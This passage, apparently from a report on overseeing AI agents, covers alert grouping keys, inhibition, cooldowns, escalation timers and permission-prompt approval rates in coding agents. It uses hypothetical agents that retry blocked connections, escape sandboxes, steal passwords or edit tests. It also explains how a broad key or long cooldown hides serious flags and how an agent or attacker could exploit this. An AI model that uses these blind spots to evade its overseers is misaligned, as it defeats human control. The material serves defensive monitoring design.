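2. When a flag arrives, compute its key from the values in those fields.
3. Look for an open incident with the same key.
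4. If there is one, attach the flag to it. Otherwise, open a new incident and send an alert.
5. Update the incident's count and the time of its latest flag.
6. Close the incident after a quiet period in which no matching flag arrives.

InfluxData's *pagerduty.dedupKey() function*, a manual page from a database company, describes one way to do the second step. The function sorts the fields, joins them and converts the result into a fixed-length code, so identical fields always give the same key. By default it leaves out the start time, stop time and severity level. If the key included the time, each repeat would get a different key and open its own incident.

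The quiet period has to be longer than the usual gap between repeats. If an agent retries every minute and the software closes incidents after 30 seconds, every attempt opens a new incident. If the software waits a week, it may attach an unrelated attempt to an incident that people have stopped checking. Many programs wait longer after each failure, so a quiet period that suits the first few attempts may be too short for later ones.

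### Choosing the key

Suppose an agent retries a blocked connection every minute for four hours, and the monitor flags it 240 times. A blocked request would normally go in the log, but this company pages an engineer about attempts to reach this address. She would get 240 pages without grouping, but only one if the monitor groups alerts by run, rule and destination.

Now suppose 30 parallel runs of the agent do the same thing, perhaps because they all received the same faulty instruction. The monitor raises 7,200 flags, and the number of pages depends on the key.

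| Grouping key | Pages | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7,200 | Every retry interrupts her |
| Run, rule and destination | 30 | She gets a page for each run, though one correction may fix them all |
| Rule and destination | 1 | Another run's flag may go unnoticed |
| Rule only | 1 | Attempts to reach other addresses may also go unnoticed |

The key without the run number looks best for the first thirty runs, but it can hide a serious flag from a later one. If a thirty-first run tries to send a stolen password to the same address, it breaks the same rule, so the software adds its flag to the open incident and the count rises from 7,200 to 7,201. The software doesn't page the engineer, who has already decided that the incident is a harmless retry loop.

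A useful test is whether one response would deal with both signals. Correcting the instruction would stop all 30 retry loops, so they belong together. Someone would still have to revoke the stolen password, so the key should include a field that separates attempts to send data from attempts to fetch it. The company could then leave the run number out of the key without hiding this particular case, though it would have to think of the distinction beforehand.

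Grouping also changes a monitor's measured precision. If the engineer gets 240 correct pages about one retry loop and ten unrelated false alarms, 96 percent of her pages are correct. After grouping, she gets one correct page and ten false ones, a precision of 9 percent. The monitor is no worse than before, because the repeated pages had inflated the earlier figure. A company should measure precision after grouping if it wants to know how often a page will be worth answering.

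### Alertmanager and PagerDuty

Prometheus is open-source software that monitors computer systems, and its Alertmanager program decides which alerts to send to whom. The Prometheus page *Alertmanager* gives the example of a network failure that cuts off half the copies of a service from their database. Each disconnected copy sends its own alert, so hundreds arrive at once. If the operator has set Alertmanager to group alerts by cluster (a set of linked machines) and alert name, she receives one notification and can still see which copies lost their connection.

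An AI developer could group by rule and destination in the same way and list the affected runs in the message. According to Prometheus' *Configuration*, Alertmanager sends another notification after a configurable delay when a new alert joins an existing group. If each run had its own alert, the thirty-first run would trigger another message. But the engineer might see only one more number in the list unless the message described what that run had done.

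PagerDuty's *Event Management* describes a different approach. The customer's monitoring software sends a deduplication key with each event. If no open incident has that key, PagerDuty opens one. Otherwise, it adds the event to the existing incident's log without sending another notification, so if the key is too broad, no one might be notified of the thirty-first run.

Small mistakes can also prevent grouping. PagerDuty's keys are case-sensitive, so "Run-17" and "run-17" open separate incidents, and an event without a key always opens a new one. Two events with the same key also open separate incidents if they reach PagerDuty through different integrations, its connections to other software. A transcript monitor and a network monitor could therefore page someone twice about one escape even if their developers had agreed on a key.

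One of PagerDuty's settings for email alerts groups them much more broadly. It opens a new incident only if the service has no open incident, and otherwise attaches the email to the existing one. That could suit a service with only one possible fault, but it would be dangerous for a general AI monitor, because the report of a sandbox escape could be attached to an unresolved incident about a blocked download.

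PagerDuty recommends these methods for preventing notification fatigue. They necessarily reduce the number of pages, but PagerDuty's guide doesn't measure whether people then respond better, for example by taking the remaining page more seriously.

### Inhibition

A grouping key won't merge alerts whose key fields differ, such as the level and pressure alarms from one shut valve. *Inhibition* can handle these by muting certain alerts while another is active. In Prometheus's example, when an alert reports that an entire cluster is unreachable, Alertmanager mutes the other alerts about that cluster.

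An inhibition rule specifies a source alert, the target alerts it mutes, and the labels whose values must match in both. If a network failure cuts off every agent on a cluster from its tools, the alert for that failure could be the source and the agents' repeated connection errors could be the targets. The matching label would be the cluster, so errors on other clusters would still produce alerts. The rule should not mute an alert about an agent reading passwords, because a network failure doesn't explain that.

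A muting rule that compares the wrong label can mute far more alerts than its author intended. Prometheus treats a missing label as empty, so two alerts that both lack the label count as a match. Suppose an engineer wants an escape alert to mute minor alerts about the same run. She sets the rule to compare "run_id", but the monitor's alerts use the label "run". Since none of the alerts has a "run_id", an escape alert about one run mutes minor alerts about every run.

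Grafana, which makes another monitoring tool, warns in its documentation that badly configured inhibition rules can silently suppress alerts and make problems harder to detect. It recommends silences or scheduled muting for most uses. Inhibition also depends on the source alert being correct. If a network failure alert is false, the connection errors it mutes may be the only sign of the real problem.

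### When the monitor changes its wording

Exact keys work well if ordinary software fills in the fields, because it writes the same destination the same way each time. A language model may be less consistent, labelling three identical retries "unauthorised network access", "attempted sandbox escape" and "excessive retries".

If the grouping key includes the run and this label, 30 runs could produce up to 90 pages instead of 30. If it includes the model's free-text description, almost all 7,200 flags could open separate incidents.

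The simplest remedy is to build the grouping key from recorded facts, such as the run number, the tool and the destination, and use the model's description only in the message. This is harder for behaviour such as misleading a user about test results, which may leave no address or file name to compare. The developer could make the model choose from a short list of categories, but it might still alternate between two that overlap.

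*Similarity clustering* groups similar signals even if they don't match exactly. For text, software can convert each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings have similar numbers, and merge those that are close enough. If the threshold is too strict, repeats stay separate, but if it is too loose, the software may merge signals about different behavior. For example, it may merge a signal about an agent that read a password file to test a login page with one about an agent that leaked a password by sending the file elsewhere, since the two descriptions may share most of their words.

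Software can also wrongly group signals that have little in common through a chain of similar ones. If it adds a flag to a group whenever the flag resembles any one member, a search for another route may join a retry, and an attempt to steal credentials may then join because it resembles the search. This method is called single-link clustering, and Julisch reports that it performed rather poorly in virtually all simulation studies.

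Julisch's own method used categories that a person had defined in advance. It could describe an address as a "web server", for example, and then more generally as a "server", until enough alarms matched the same description. It never merged different types of alarm, because Julisch found that keeping them separate made the groups easier to understand. To make the results more robust, he ran the method on two overlapping samples of each log and discarded any group that did not appear in both.

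Julisch recognised that no such method could guarantee that the alarms in a group had the same cause, so a person had to check the results, which took one to two hours per log. That is reasonable for a monthly review, but a system that pages people has to group each flag within seconds, before anyone can check the grouping.

There is also little evidence from live use. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 30 studies of AI methods for linking related security alerts and found that the representative ones relied overwhelmingly on public test data or simulations. Until there is better evidence, a developer could use similarity clustering to arrange the queue and suggest links between incidents, and use exact keys to decide whether to send a page. A mistaken link would then inconvenience the reviewer but would not stop a page.

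### Keeping serious signals visible

Even with a carefully chosen key, the software will sometimes attach a serious signal to an incident that someone has already dismissed. An agent could also exploit a broad key by committing a trivial violation before a more serious one, so that the software groups both into the same incident.

Each alert should therefore show how many flags it contains and how they are spread across runs, destinations and time. "Blocked connection, 7,200 flags, 30 runs, one destination, four hours" is much more informative than "blocked connection". A breakdown by run can also reveal outliers. If 29 runs each have 240 flags and one has only 12, the engineer should find out why that run stopped trying, since it may have found another way to connect. Julisch gave his reviewers similar breakdowns and let them open a group to inspect the individual alarms.

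The number of alerts in a group is a poor measure of danger, though. Yang (2024), in slides on alerts at a security operations centre, reported that only 22 of 163,878 alerts were related to an attack in which someone compromised an account and used it for scanning. In another case, only one of 24,921 alerts was related to an internal account that was mining cryptocurrency. Reviewers who always open the largest groups first could easily miss attacks like these.

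A rise in severity should open a new incident. Including the severity level in the key would do this, but it would also open a new incident when severity falls from high to moderate. A better method is to record the highest level so far and open a new incident only when a flag exceeds it. InfluxData's default key leaves out severity, so a developer who uses it would need to make this comparison separately.

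A new target should normally open a new incident too, because an agent that has moved on to another system may need a different response. But if an agent scans 500 addresses, this rule produces 500 pages. For scans, the software could keep one incident for the run and alert the engineer again when the number of addresses passes 10 and then 100. An address that holds sensitive data should still get its own page.

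The system also needs to keep every raw flag, including those that never produced a notification. PagerDuty stores the alerts it suppresses, though they don't appear in its mobile app. Alertmanager has an optional limit on the number of active alerts with the same name. Once it reaches that limit, it drops new ones and records only how many it has dropped. The limit keeps the system from being overwhelmed, but a developer who uses it should store the flags somewhere else first.

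With a full record, the team can test a new grouping key on last month's flags before using it. They can count the pages it would have sent and check whether each serious case would have produced its own page. If the key would have hidden the stolen password among the retries, they can add the missing field.

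## Setting cooldowns, reminders and escalation

Once the software has grouped an agent's 240 flags into one incident, it still needs rules for when to page the engineer, when to remind her and when to call someone else. These rules are mostly timers, which must be long enough to prevent the repeated pages that grouping was meant to stop, but not so long that she may hear about a second problem hours late.

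### Five timers

| Timer | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Delay before the first notice | How long the software waits before telling anyone about a new problem |
| Cooldown | The minimum time before it may send another notification for the same grouping key |
| Reminder interval | How long an open incident can go before it notifies someone again, even if nothing new has happened |
| Escalation timeout | How long a page can go unanswered before it contacts someone else |
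| Quiet period | How long the flags must stop before it closes the incident |

A cooldown and a reminder interval are easy to confuse because they can produce the same pages. If an agent retries a connection every minute and each retry is flagged, the engineer gets a page every half hour with either a 30-minute cooldown or 30-minute reminders. The two settings differ when the flags stop. Suppose an agent sends a password to an outside address once and does nothing else wrong. With only a cooldown, the engineer gets one page and no other, even if she sleeps through it, because there are no further flags. With a reminder interval, the software pages her again because the incident is still open.

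That works only if the incident stays open. If the software closes it after ten quiet minutes, the reminders stop too, even though the thief still has the password. Only a person should be able to close an incident like this.

The monitor's schedule adds to the delay before the first notice. OpenAI is aiming for gaps of at most 30 minutes between checks on some of its traffic. If a monitor checks an agent every 30 minutes, the next check comes an average of 15 minutes after a problem starts.

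### Alertmanager's timers

Alertmanager, the notification program described in the previous section, has three main timers. According to Prometheus, *group_wait* sets how long Alertmanager waits before sending the first notification for a new group of alerts (30 seconds by default). After that, *group_interval* sets how often it checks the group for changes (five minutes by default). If nothing has changed, *repeat_interval* sets how long it waits before repeating a notification (four hours by default).

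Suppose an agent run triggers an alert at midnight. Alertmanager sends the first notification 30 seconds later and then checks the group every five minutes, at 12:05:30, 12:10:30 and so on. If a second run triggers its own alert in the same group at 12:07, the engineer hears about it at 12:10:30. If nothing else changes, the next notification comes at about 4:10 a.m.

The timing of reminders is approximate. Alertmanager can repeat a notification only when it checks the group, so it rounds a repeat interval of 12 minutes up to 15. An engineer quoted in Red Hat's *Clarify meaning of repeat_interval setting in Alertmanager config* described the exact timing of repeats as nondeterministic. A difference of a few minutes hardly matters when reminders are four hours apart, but it could matter to someone who wants them every five minutes.

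Even with the four-hour default, the engineer can get notifications more often than every four hours, because Alertmanager sends another at the next five-minute check whenever an alert joins the group or one in it resolves. If 30 runs start misbehaving at different times during the night and each has its own alert, she could get about 30 notifications. One alert that kept resolving and returning could produce up to 48 in four hours.

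Blocking all of these would be a mistake, because one of them might report the run with the stolen password. Even that report could be delayed almost five minutes, until the next check. A developer can avoid this delay by sending the most serious alerts through a separate route with its own grouping and shorter timers.

### Waiting before the first page

Many problems go away by themselves within a few minutes, and delaying alerts can prevent pages about them. Prometheus' *Alerting rules* describes a "for" setting that delays an alert until its condition has lasted a certain time, such as ten minutes. Grafana's *Alert rule evaluation* calls this timer the pending period.

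Robust Perception's *For Clause*, a lesson from a Prometheus training course, recommends a delay of at least five minutes before an alert fires. It adds that an on-call engineer usually takes about five minutes to reach her laptop and start debugging, so the delay roughly doubles the time before she begins. This is reasonable advice for a slow website, which may recover before she starts debugging.

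Hospital research suggests that much shorter delays could also remove many alarms. *Improving alarm performance in the medical intensive care unit* (Görges, Markewitz and Westenskow, 2009) describes 200 hours of observation in the rooms of 22 patients on breathing machines. An observer recorded 1,214 alarms, about six an hour. Staff took relevant action within five minutes of 23 percent of them, usually to deal with equipment such as a drug pump. They ignored or silenced 41 percent, and no one qualified to act responded to the other 36 percent.

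The median alarm lasted 17 seconds. Görges and colleagues calculated that a 14-second delay would have removed about half of the alarms that led to no action, and a 19-second delay would have removed 67 percent. If the equipment had also recognised routine care, such as washing a patient or clearing an airway, the number of these alarms would have fallen from 934 to 274.

The study calculated the effect of the delay from the recorded lengths of the alarms and did not test it on patients. It also classified each alarm by how staff responded, which tells us little about whether the patient was in danger. If everyone missed an emergency that set off a ten-second alarm, the study would have counted that alarm among those worth removing.

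Still, many of the problems ended without help. *Signal processing, human factors, and modelling to support bedside care* (Görges, 2011), a dissertation that reprints the study, reported that 34 percent of the alarms stopped while no staff were in the room. Some medical definitions also allow time for a delay. *Retrospective analysis of pulse oximeter alarm settings in an intensive care unit* gives the example of a patient whose blood oxygen stays below 90 percent for at least a minute. An alarm that waited 19 seconds would still sound well within that minute.

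A later study of infants with lung disease, *Alarm Burden in Infants With Bronchopulmonary Dysplasia*, estimated how many alarms 20 families would hear at home with different monitor settings. With an alarm limit of 90 percent blood oxygen and no delay, the median was about 23 alarms in eight hours. With a limit of 80 percent and a 15-second delay, it was less than one. But much of that reduction could come from the lower limit rather than the delay, and alarm counts don't measure whether the babies would be as safe.

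Writing about the intensive-care study, the physician David Pierson suggested in *Reducing Ineffective and False Alarms in the ICU* (2009) that a delay might be safe if alarms for certain crucial events, such as a stopped heart, still sounded immediately.

### The one-second delay at Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle driving itself with Uber's software struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

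The NTSB's report on the crash describes a feature called *action suppression*. When the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, unless the operator took control first. Uber said it added this delay because it was concerned that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

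That night, the system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. After the one-second delay, the alert sounded with 0.2 seconds left. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman.

The delay was one of several failures. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Even an immediate alert would have given this operator only 1.2 seconds to look up, understand the danger and react. Uber had also designed the software not to brake hard when a crash was unavoidable, even to reduce the force of the impact. And it had deactivated the car's original collision warning and automatic braking, a possible backup, while its own software was driving.

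The length of a delay should be judged against the time available to respond. Görges proposed a 19-second delay, but a patient with slowly falling oxygen may have minutes. Uber's delay was only one second, which was most of the time left before the crash in Tempe.

It also matters whether the problem ends when the signal ends. If a service slows down and recovers within five minutes, an engineer has nothing to repair. But if an agent copies a password file in 20 seconds, the danger remains after the copying stops. A rule that required the activity to last five minutes would never page anyone about it. Alertmanager could also hide it, because by default it sends nothing if an alert resolves within the first 30 seconds. A developer should therefore keep such an alert active until someone has dealt with the consequences.

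The Tempe software had another fault. It first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her among "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". After each change, it predicted her path without using her earlier movements. An AI monitor that keeps changing its description of a problem could fail in a similar way. If the problem must last five minutes before the monitor pages anyone, and each new description restarts the clock, the page may never go out.

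A cooldown would not have delayed the alert at Tempe, because a cooldown begins only after the first notification. By then the software has at least sent someone a message, though she may not have read it, whereas nobody knows about the problem during a delay before the first page. A team that wants fewer repeated pages can therefore use a long cooldown without delaying the first page.

Software can sometimes act first and let a person reverse the decision, as when a user resumes a session that OpenAI's monitor has wrongly paused. Pausing first is usually safer than waiting, because an unnecessary pause only wastes some work. Sudden braking on a public road can cause a crash, so Uber's worry about false alarms was more reasonable for a car than it would be for most coding agents.

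### Flapping

An alert is *flapping* when it repeatedly opens and closes in a short time. Suppose a developer wants an alert when at least 5 percent of the attempts in a training run are flagged for test-gaming. The software checks every ten minutes, and for four hours the share alternates between 4.9 and 5.1 percent. The alert opens 12 times, though the share has barely changed. If the software also sends a message each time the alert closes, it sends 24 messages in total.

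The usual remedy is to open and close the alert at different thresholds. If it opens at 5 percent and closes only when the share falls below 4, these small changes produce one incident. The drawback is that a fall to 4.2 percent leaves the incident open, so a later rise to 5.3 doesn't produce a new alert. A much larger rise, perhaps to 10 percent, should trigger another notification anyway.

Some software detects flapping directly. Naemon, a program that monitors computers and services, stores the results of the last 21 checks and calculates how often the state changed between them. In an example from Nagios, a similar program, the state changed 7 times out of a possible 20, or 35 percent. Nagios gives recent changes more weight, which lowers the figure to 31 percent in this example. It marks flapping as started when the weighted figure rises above a high threshold, and as ended when it falls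 below a lower one.

Flapping can also be a sign of a real problem. Naemon's documentation lists network problems among the causes of flapping, along with badly chosen thresholds. A single message that an alert has been flapping for an hour may be more likely than 24 separate messages to prompt someone to find the cause.

A quiet period, called "keep_firing_for" in Prometheus, also prevents flapping. But a participant in Mitterer's *what to do about flapping alerts?* (2024), a discussion among Prometheus users, pointed out that it can hide a new failure. If the setting is ten minutes and a machine fails within ten minutes of the end of maintenance, the software continues the old alert instead of raising a new one. An AI monitor with a long quiet period could hide a new violation in the same way.

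### How many pages a cooldown prevents

An incident that lasts *D*, with a reminder every *R*, produces *D*/*R* pages, rounded up. This includes the initial page and assumes that no acknowledgement stops the reminders. A four-hour incident therefore produces 48 pages at five-minute intervals, 8 at 30-minute intervals and 1 at four-hour intervals.

Increasing the interval from five minutes to 30 minutes prevents 40 pages, while increasing it further to four hours prevents only seven more.

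The interval can also grow during the incident. If it starts at 15 minutes and doubles each time, the engineer gets five pages in four hours, at 0, 15, 45, 105 and 225 minutes. A fixed 15-minute interval would give her 16. Doubling gives her an early reminder in case she missed the first page, without continuing at that rate all night. But the gaps soon become very long. The sixth page would come almost eight hours after the first, so a team that uses doubling should set a maximum gap.

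### What a cooldown can hide

A long cooldown is risky because a separate incident may have the same grouping key. If such incidents arrive independently and at random, at an average rate *r*, the chance that at least one falls inside a cooldown of length *C* is

1 − e^(−*rC*)

where *e* is about 2.718. The table uses a rate of one a day and assumes that the software mentions any hidden incident when the cooldown ends.

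| Cooldown | Pages in a four-hour incident | Chance of hiding another incident | Mean wait for a hidden incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 48 | 0.3% | 2.5 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 8 | 2% | 15 minutes |
| 4 hours | 1 | 15% | 2 hours |

The mean wait is *C*/2 because an incident is equally likely to arrive at any point in the cooldown. A longer cooldown hides more incidents and hides each one for longer. On average, *rC* incidents arrive during a cooldown and each waits *C*/2, so the expected total wait is *rC*²/2, or about 19 seconds for a 30-minute cooldown and 20 minutes for a four-hour one. Making the cooldown eight times as long saves seven pages in the example but multiplies the expected total wait by 64.

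Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the incident. An expected delay of twenty minutes is trivial for blocked downloads but long for sandbox escapes. If an escape happened just after a page, its alert would be delayed the full four hours.

The formula probably underestimates the danger when incidents cluster, as they often do. One faulty instruction may affect many agents, and an intruder who succeeds once may try again. If separate incidents arrive once an hour during a cluster, the chance that a four-hour cooldown hides at least one rises from 15 to 98 percent, and the chance for a 30-minute cooldown rises from 2 to 39 percent.

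The wait can also be much longer than the table suggests if the software discards notifications during a cooldown. Suppose the first incident ends after an hour and a separate one begins and ends in the second hour. When the four-hour cooldown ends, no new flag triggers a page, so the engineer never hears about the second incident. The software should hold the suppressed notifications and summarise them when the cooldown ends.

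### Before and after someone answers

A long cooldown is much easier to justify once an engineer has acknowledged the page, because another identical page would give them no new information. Until then, the first page may be on a phone with a flat battery, and a four-hour cooldown could mean that nobody hears of the problem for four hours.

Doubling the interval between reminders makes little sense before anyone has acknowledged the alert, because reminders become less frequent the longer nobody answers. It would be better to keep the early reminders frequent and notify more people. If each of three people has an independent 80 percent chance of answering, the chance that none of them does is 0.8 percent. In practice, they may all miss the page for the same reason, such as a fault in the paging app or a shared belief that the monitor is usually wrong. Escalation should therefore use more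 than one channel and, if possible, reach someone outside the team.

With an escalation timeout of 15 minutes between steps, the third person isn't paged until half an hour after the first. Shortening the timeout to one minute cuts that delay to two minutes, but it may wake all three people for a problem that the first was about to acknowledge.

Acknowledging an alert shouldn't stop every timer, because an engineer may do it at 3 a.m. and fall asleep again. The software could prompt her for an update after 30 minutes and restart the escalation if she doesn't reply. Any update, even "still reading the logs", would reset this timer, so an engineer who is working on the problem can keep the escalation from restarting.

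A team also has to decide whether a cooldown applies to an incident or to a person. If it applies to each incident, ten separate incidents can still produce ten pages in a few minutes. A cooldown for each person would prevent that, but a minor incident could then block a page about a serious one. If a person gets 19 pages a day, as with the stricter monitor in the earlier example, and the pages come from separate incidents that arrive at random, there is about a 33 percent chance that another incident will arrive within 30 minutes of any given one. A personal limit is therefore better for less urgent notifications. When urgent pages exceed what one person can handle, the software should send some of them to a colleague.

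A rise in severity or a new target should already open a new incident, and whatever the design, a cooldown must not hold back the page about it. Some other changes must also break through:

- The agent gains access to more sensitive data.
- Containment fails, for example because the agent keeps running after someone has told the software to stop it.
- The incident spreads well beyond its original size, such as from 3 agent runs to 30.

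Another attempt at the same blocked action should not interrupt the engineer during a cooldown. Neither should a routine message that the problem has ended, which the engineer can read in the morning.

### Settings for three severities

The settings below are a starting point for a team that monitors AI agents. Here, "critical" means delay could do serious harm within minutes, "high" means the problem can't wait until the next working day, and "moderate" means it can wait until then.

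| | Critical | High | Moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | An agent contacts an outside system from its sandbox | Test-gaming rises sharply in a weekend training run | An agent tries a second route to forbidden data and fails |
| Delay before first notice | None | 10 minutes if the condition may correct itself, otherwise none | Until the next daily summary |
| Reminders before acknowledgement | Every 5 minutes | Every 30 minutes | Daily summary |
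| Escalation timeout | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | 2 working days |
| After acknowledgement | Ask for an update every 30 minutes | Remind after 4 hours | No reminder |
| Closing | Only by a person | After an hour below a lower threshold | After a quiet day |

With the critical settings, the software would page a second person after five minutes and a third after ten. The third page would come 20 minutes before the automatic pause that OpenAI was developing for critical alerts nobody had dismissed.

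Moderate incidents don't need pages, but the summaries still have to arrive when someone is there to read them. Alertmanager can restrict notifications to certain hours, which it interprets as Coordinated Universal Time unless the team specifies a time zone. In winter, a Sydney team that entered 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. without a time zone would get its notifications between 7 p.m. and 3 a.m.

The page counts are arithmetic, but most of these settings rest on judgement. Alertmanager's default is one reason to choose four hours, though a default is only weak evidence that people respond well to it. The studies of repeated warnings support sending fewer repeats, but none compared cooldowns of different lengths, so they don't show how far apart the repeats should be. The five-minute and 30-minute settings are based on guesses about how quickly an agent could do harm and how long a person needs to answer.

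A team can replace some of these guesses with its own records. If nine out of ten critical pages are acknowledged within two minutes, a five-minute escalation timeout will seldom wake a second person unnecessarily. If people usually take eight minutes, most pages sent at night will wake a second person, and the team could lengthen the timeout or make the first person's phone alert louder. The team can also replay last month's incidents with a proposed cooldown and measure how long it would have delayed the alert for each separate problem.

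## Permission prompts in AI coding agents

An *approval prompt* shows the user a command that the agent proposes to run or a file that it proposes to change, and the user allows or refuses it. The agent stops until the user answers, so a cooldown can't usefully delay the prompt as it can delay a page sent while the agent keeps working.

The user is usually at her desk already, so a permission prompt doesn't wake her, but it does block her work. The agent waits until she answers, and the easiest way to clear the prompt is to approve it. Users tired of prompts therefore tend to approve quickly, whereas engineers tired of pages tend to answer late or not at all. An unanswered prompt is also safer than an unanswered page, because the agent does nothing while it waits.

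In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out that the user who wants the agent to finish her task is also supposed to check whether its actions are safe. They recommend that an agent be overseen by someone who doesn't benefit from approving its work, but a developer working alone can't arrange that.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), this meant users couldn't start a large task and walk away, and some developers bypassed the checks altogether.

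### How often users approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 percent of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97 percent. Neither figure alone shows that users have stopped reading the prompts, because a careful user would also approve 97 out of 100 commands if 97 were harmless.

Anthropic contrasts this with the plans Claude presents before starting work, 39 percent of which users reject. Users are evidently willing to say no, but a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command, and a user may reject a plan because they prefer a different design.

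Many users also turn off some or all permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62 percent of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The 62 percent figure combines very different decisions, because someone who clicks "don't ask again" once may still get prompts for most other actions.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to see whether people notice danger in permission prompts. Partway through each tester's coding session, the vendor replaced one prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. The testers refused only 13.6 percent of the time. The classifier in *auto mode*, which reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Together, the testers and the classifier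 would have blocked 89.6 percent, barely more than the classifier alone.

The testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Habituation could explain this decline, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who worked fastest and read least. Their approval of about 83 percent even at the start is a bigger problem. They may already have had a habit of approving prompts, or they may not have understood the commands, in which case sending fewer prompts wouldn't help much. Developers on real projects might do better, since the testers had none of their own code at risk.

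Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged. A model graded them for harm and found harmful actions that the user had not explicitly asked for, at the level of damage to a live production system, in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because nobody assigned users to a mode at random, and the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to favour auto mode, which lets customers run its agents for longer. It made auto mode the default on several subscription plans from 14 August.

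Requiring approval may give people very little control over an agent. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if people approve as a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than its settings suggest.

### Whether experienced users watch instead

A user who stops approving each action might still follow the agent's work and step in when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined this using millions of interactions with the company's products. According to The Decoder, new users let Claude Code run with full auto-approval in about 20 percent of sessions, rising to more than 40 percent by around 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in around 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for users with around 10 sessions.

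Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and intervening. That's plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't measure how closely people watch. A user who leaves an agent alone for an hour and one who watches every command and finds no fault both count as not interrupting. Auto-approval may also make turns longer, giving the user more chances to interrupt each one. Someone who approves actions individually can reject a bad command at the prompt, so she has less need to interrupt.

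Some of the rise in auto-approval may come from people finding the setting. Claude Code asked for manual approval by default at the time, so even new users who would have preferred auto-approval started without it. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more comfortable with agents from the beginning than those who quit after ten.

*SWE-chat* (2026), an independent study of coding sessions by real users, found that users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5 to 5.2 percent of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3 percent of turns. But users interrupted or objected to its work on about half of their prompts. Objecting after the agent has finished can still lead it to fix a badly written function, but can't prevent it from deleting a database.

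In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) asked 17 experienced developers how they supervise software agents. The developers described four kinds of work: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it run, and reviewing the result. They rarely watched the agent run, and most never deliberately looked at its reasoning as it worked. Those who did mostly skimmed it.

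These developers didn't watch the agent work, which counts against the idea that watching has replaced approval. But they had a good reason not to watch, because they usually gave the agent small tasks that it finished quickly, and they could wait for the result. Many put their effort into the plan, which fits the high rate at which plans are rejected in Claude Code. One developer kept a list of things that the agent must never delete.

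In the interviews, developers most often discussed reviewing the agent's work at the end, and they took shortcuts there too. Some read the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Others took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, which is risky when the agent can edit the tests. Developers using an unfamiliar programming language often had to trust the agent because they couldn't judge the code. Some developers were much stricter, and one said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line."

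Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed the 17 developers in July and August 2025, before auto mode existed, and 12 of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The study therefore can't show how common these habits are now. Together with Anthropic's figures, it suggests that experienced users still oversee their agents, but mostly before and after the work, which leaves little protection against an irreversible action during it.

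### How many actions to send for review

A product that asks for approval of everything may wear out the person reviewing its requests. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled this problem with 125 actions that a coding agent might take, many of them deliberately hard to judge. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block, and counted the last two groups (83 actions) as dangerous. Simple rules and a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. A guard then allowed every action below a chosen score and sent the rest to a simulated reviewer.

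With a reviewer who never tired, the safest policy would be to send everything. Turan's reviewer is perfect at first but gets worse after a certain number of reviews, *C*. The chance of catching a dangerous action at the *n*th review is

*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

If *C* is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, but the catch rate falls to 60 percent by the 45th review and is 20 percent from the 65th onwards. Turan tried different thresholds and counted the dangerous actions that either the guard or the tired reviewer allowed.

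| Reviews before fatigue (*C*) | Safest share to send | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if everything is sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A smaller example shows why sending the reviewer fewer actions can help. Suppose 10 of 100 actions are dangerous, in random order, and *C* is 25. If she reviews all 100, she catches about 5.6 of the 10 on average, according to the formula. Now suppose the guard allows 50 actions itself, only one of which is dangerous. She reviews the other 50 and catches about 7.8 of the nine dangerous ones, because she reaches them earlier, while she is still alert.

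This works only if the guard is reasonably good. If it picked the 50 actions at random, five dangerous ones would get through immediately and she would catch only about four of the others. In this model a tired reviewer still catches a fifth of the dangerous actions, so asking her is better than allowing actions blindly. Fatigue therefore justifies fewer prompts only if the product can also tell which actions are probably safe.

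Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones. With *C* at 25, when the guard sent 88 percent of the harmless actions for review, the attack succeeded 40 percent of the time after 50 harmless actions. When the guard sent only 26 percent, the reviewer stayed alert until the attacker had added about 100, after which the attack began to succeed. Sending fewer harmless actions for review therefore means the attacker has to add more of them, but it doesn't prevent the attack.

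Turan's work involved no human reviewers. Turan chose the fatigue formula without fitting it to data, and acknowledges that the main result follows directly from it. Anthropic's testers got worse as prompts accumulated, which broadly matches the formula's decline, but they started at 17 percent, not 100. The formula also doesn't account for recovery after rest.

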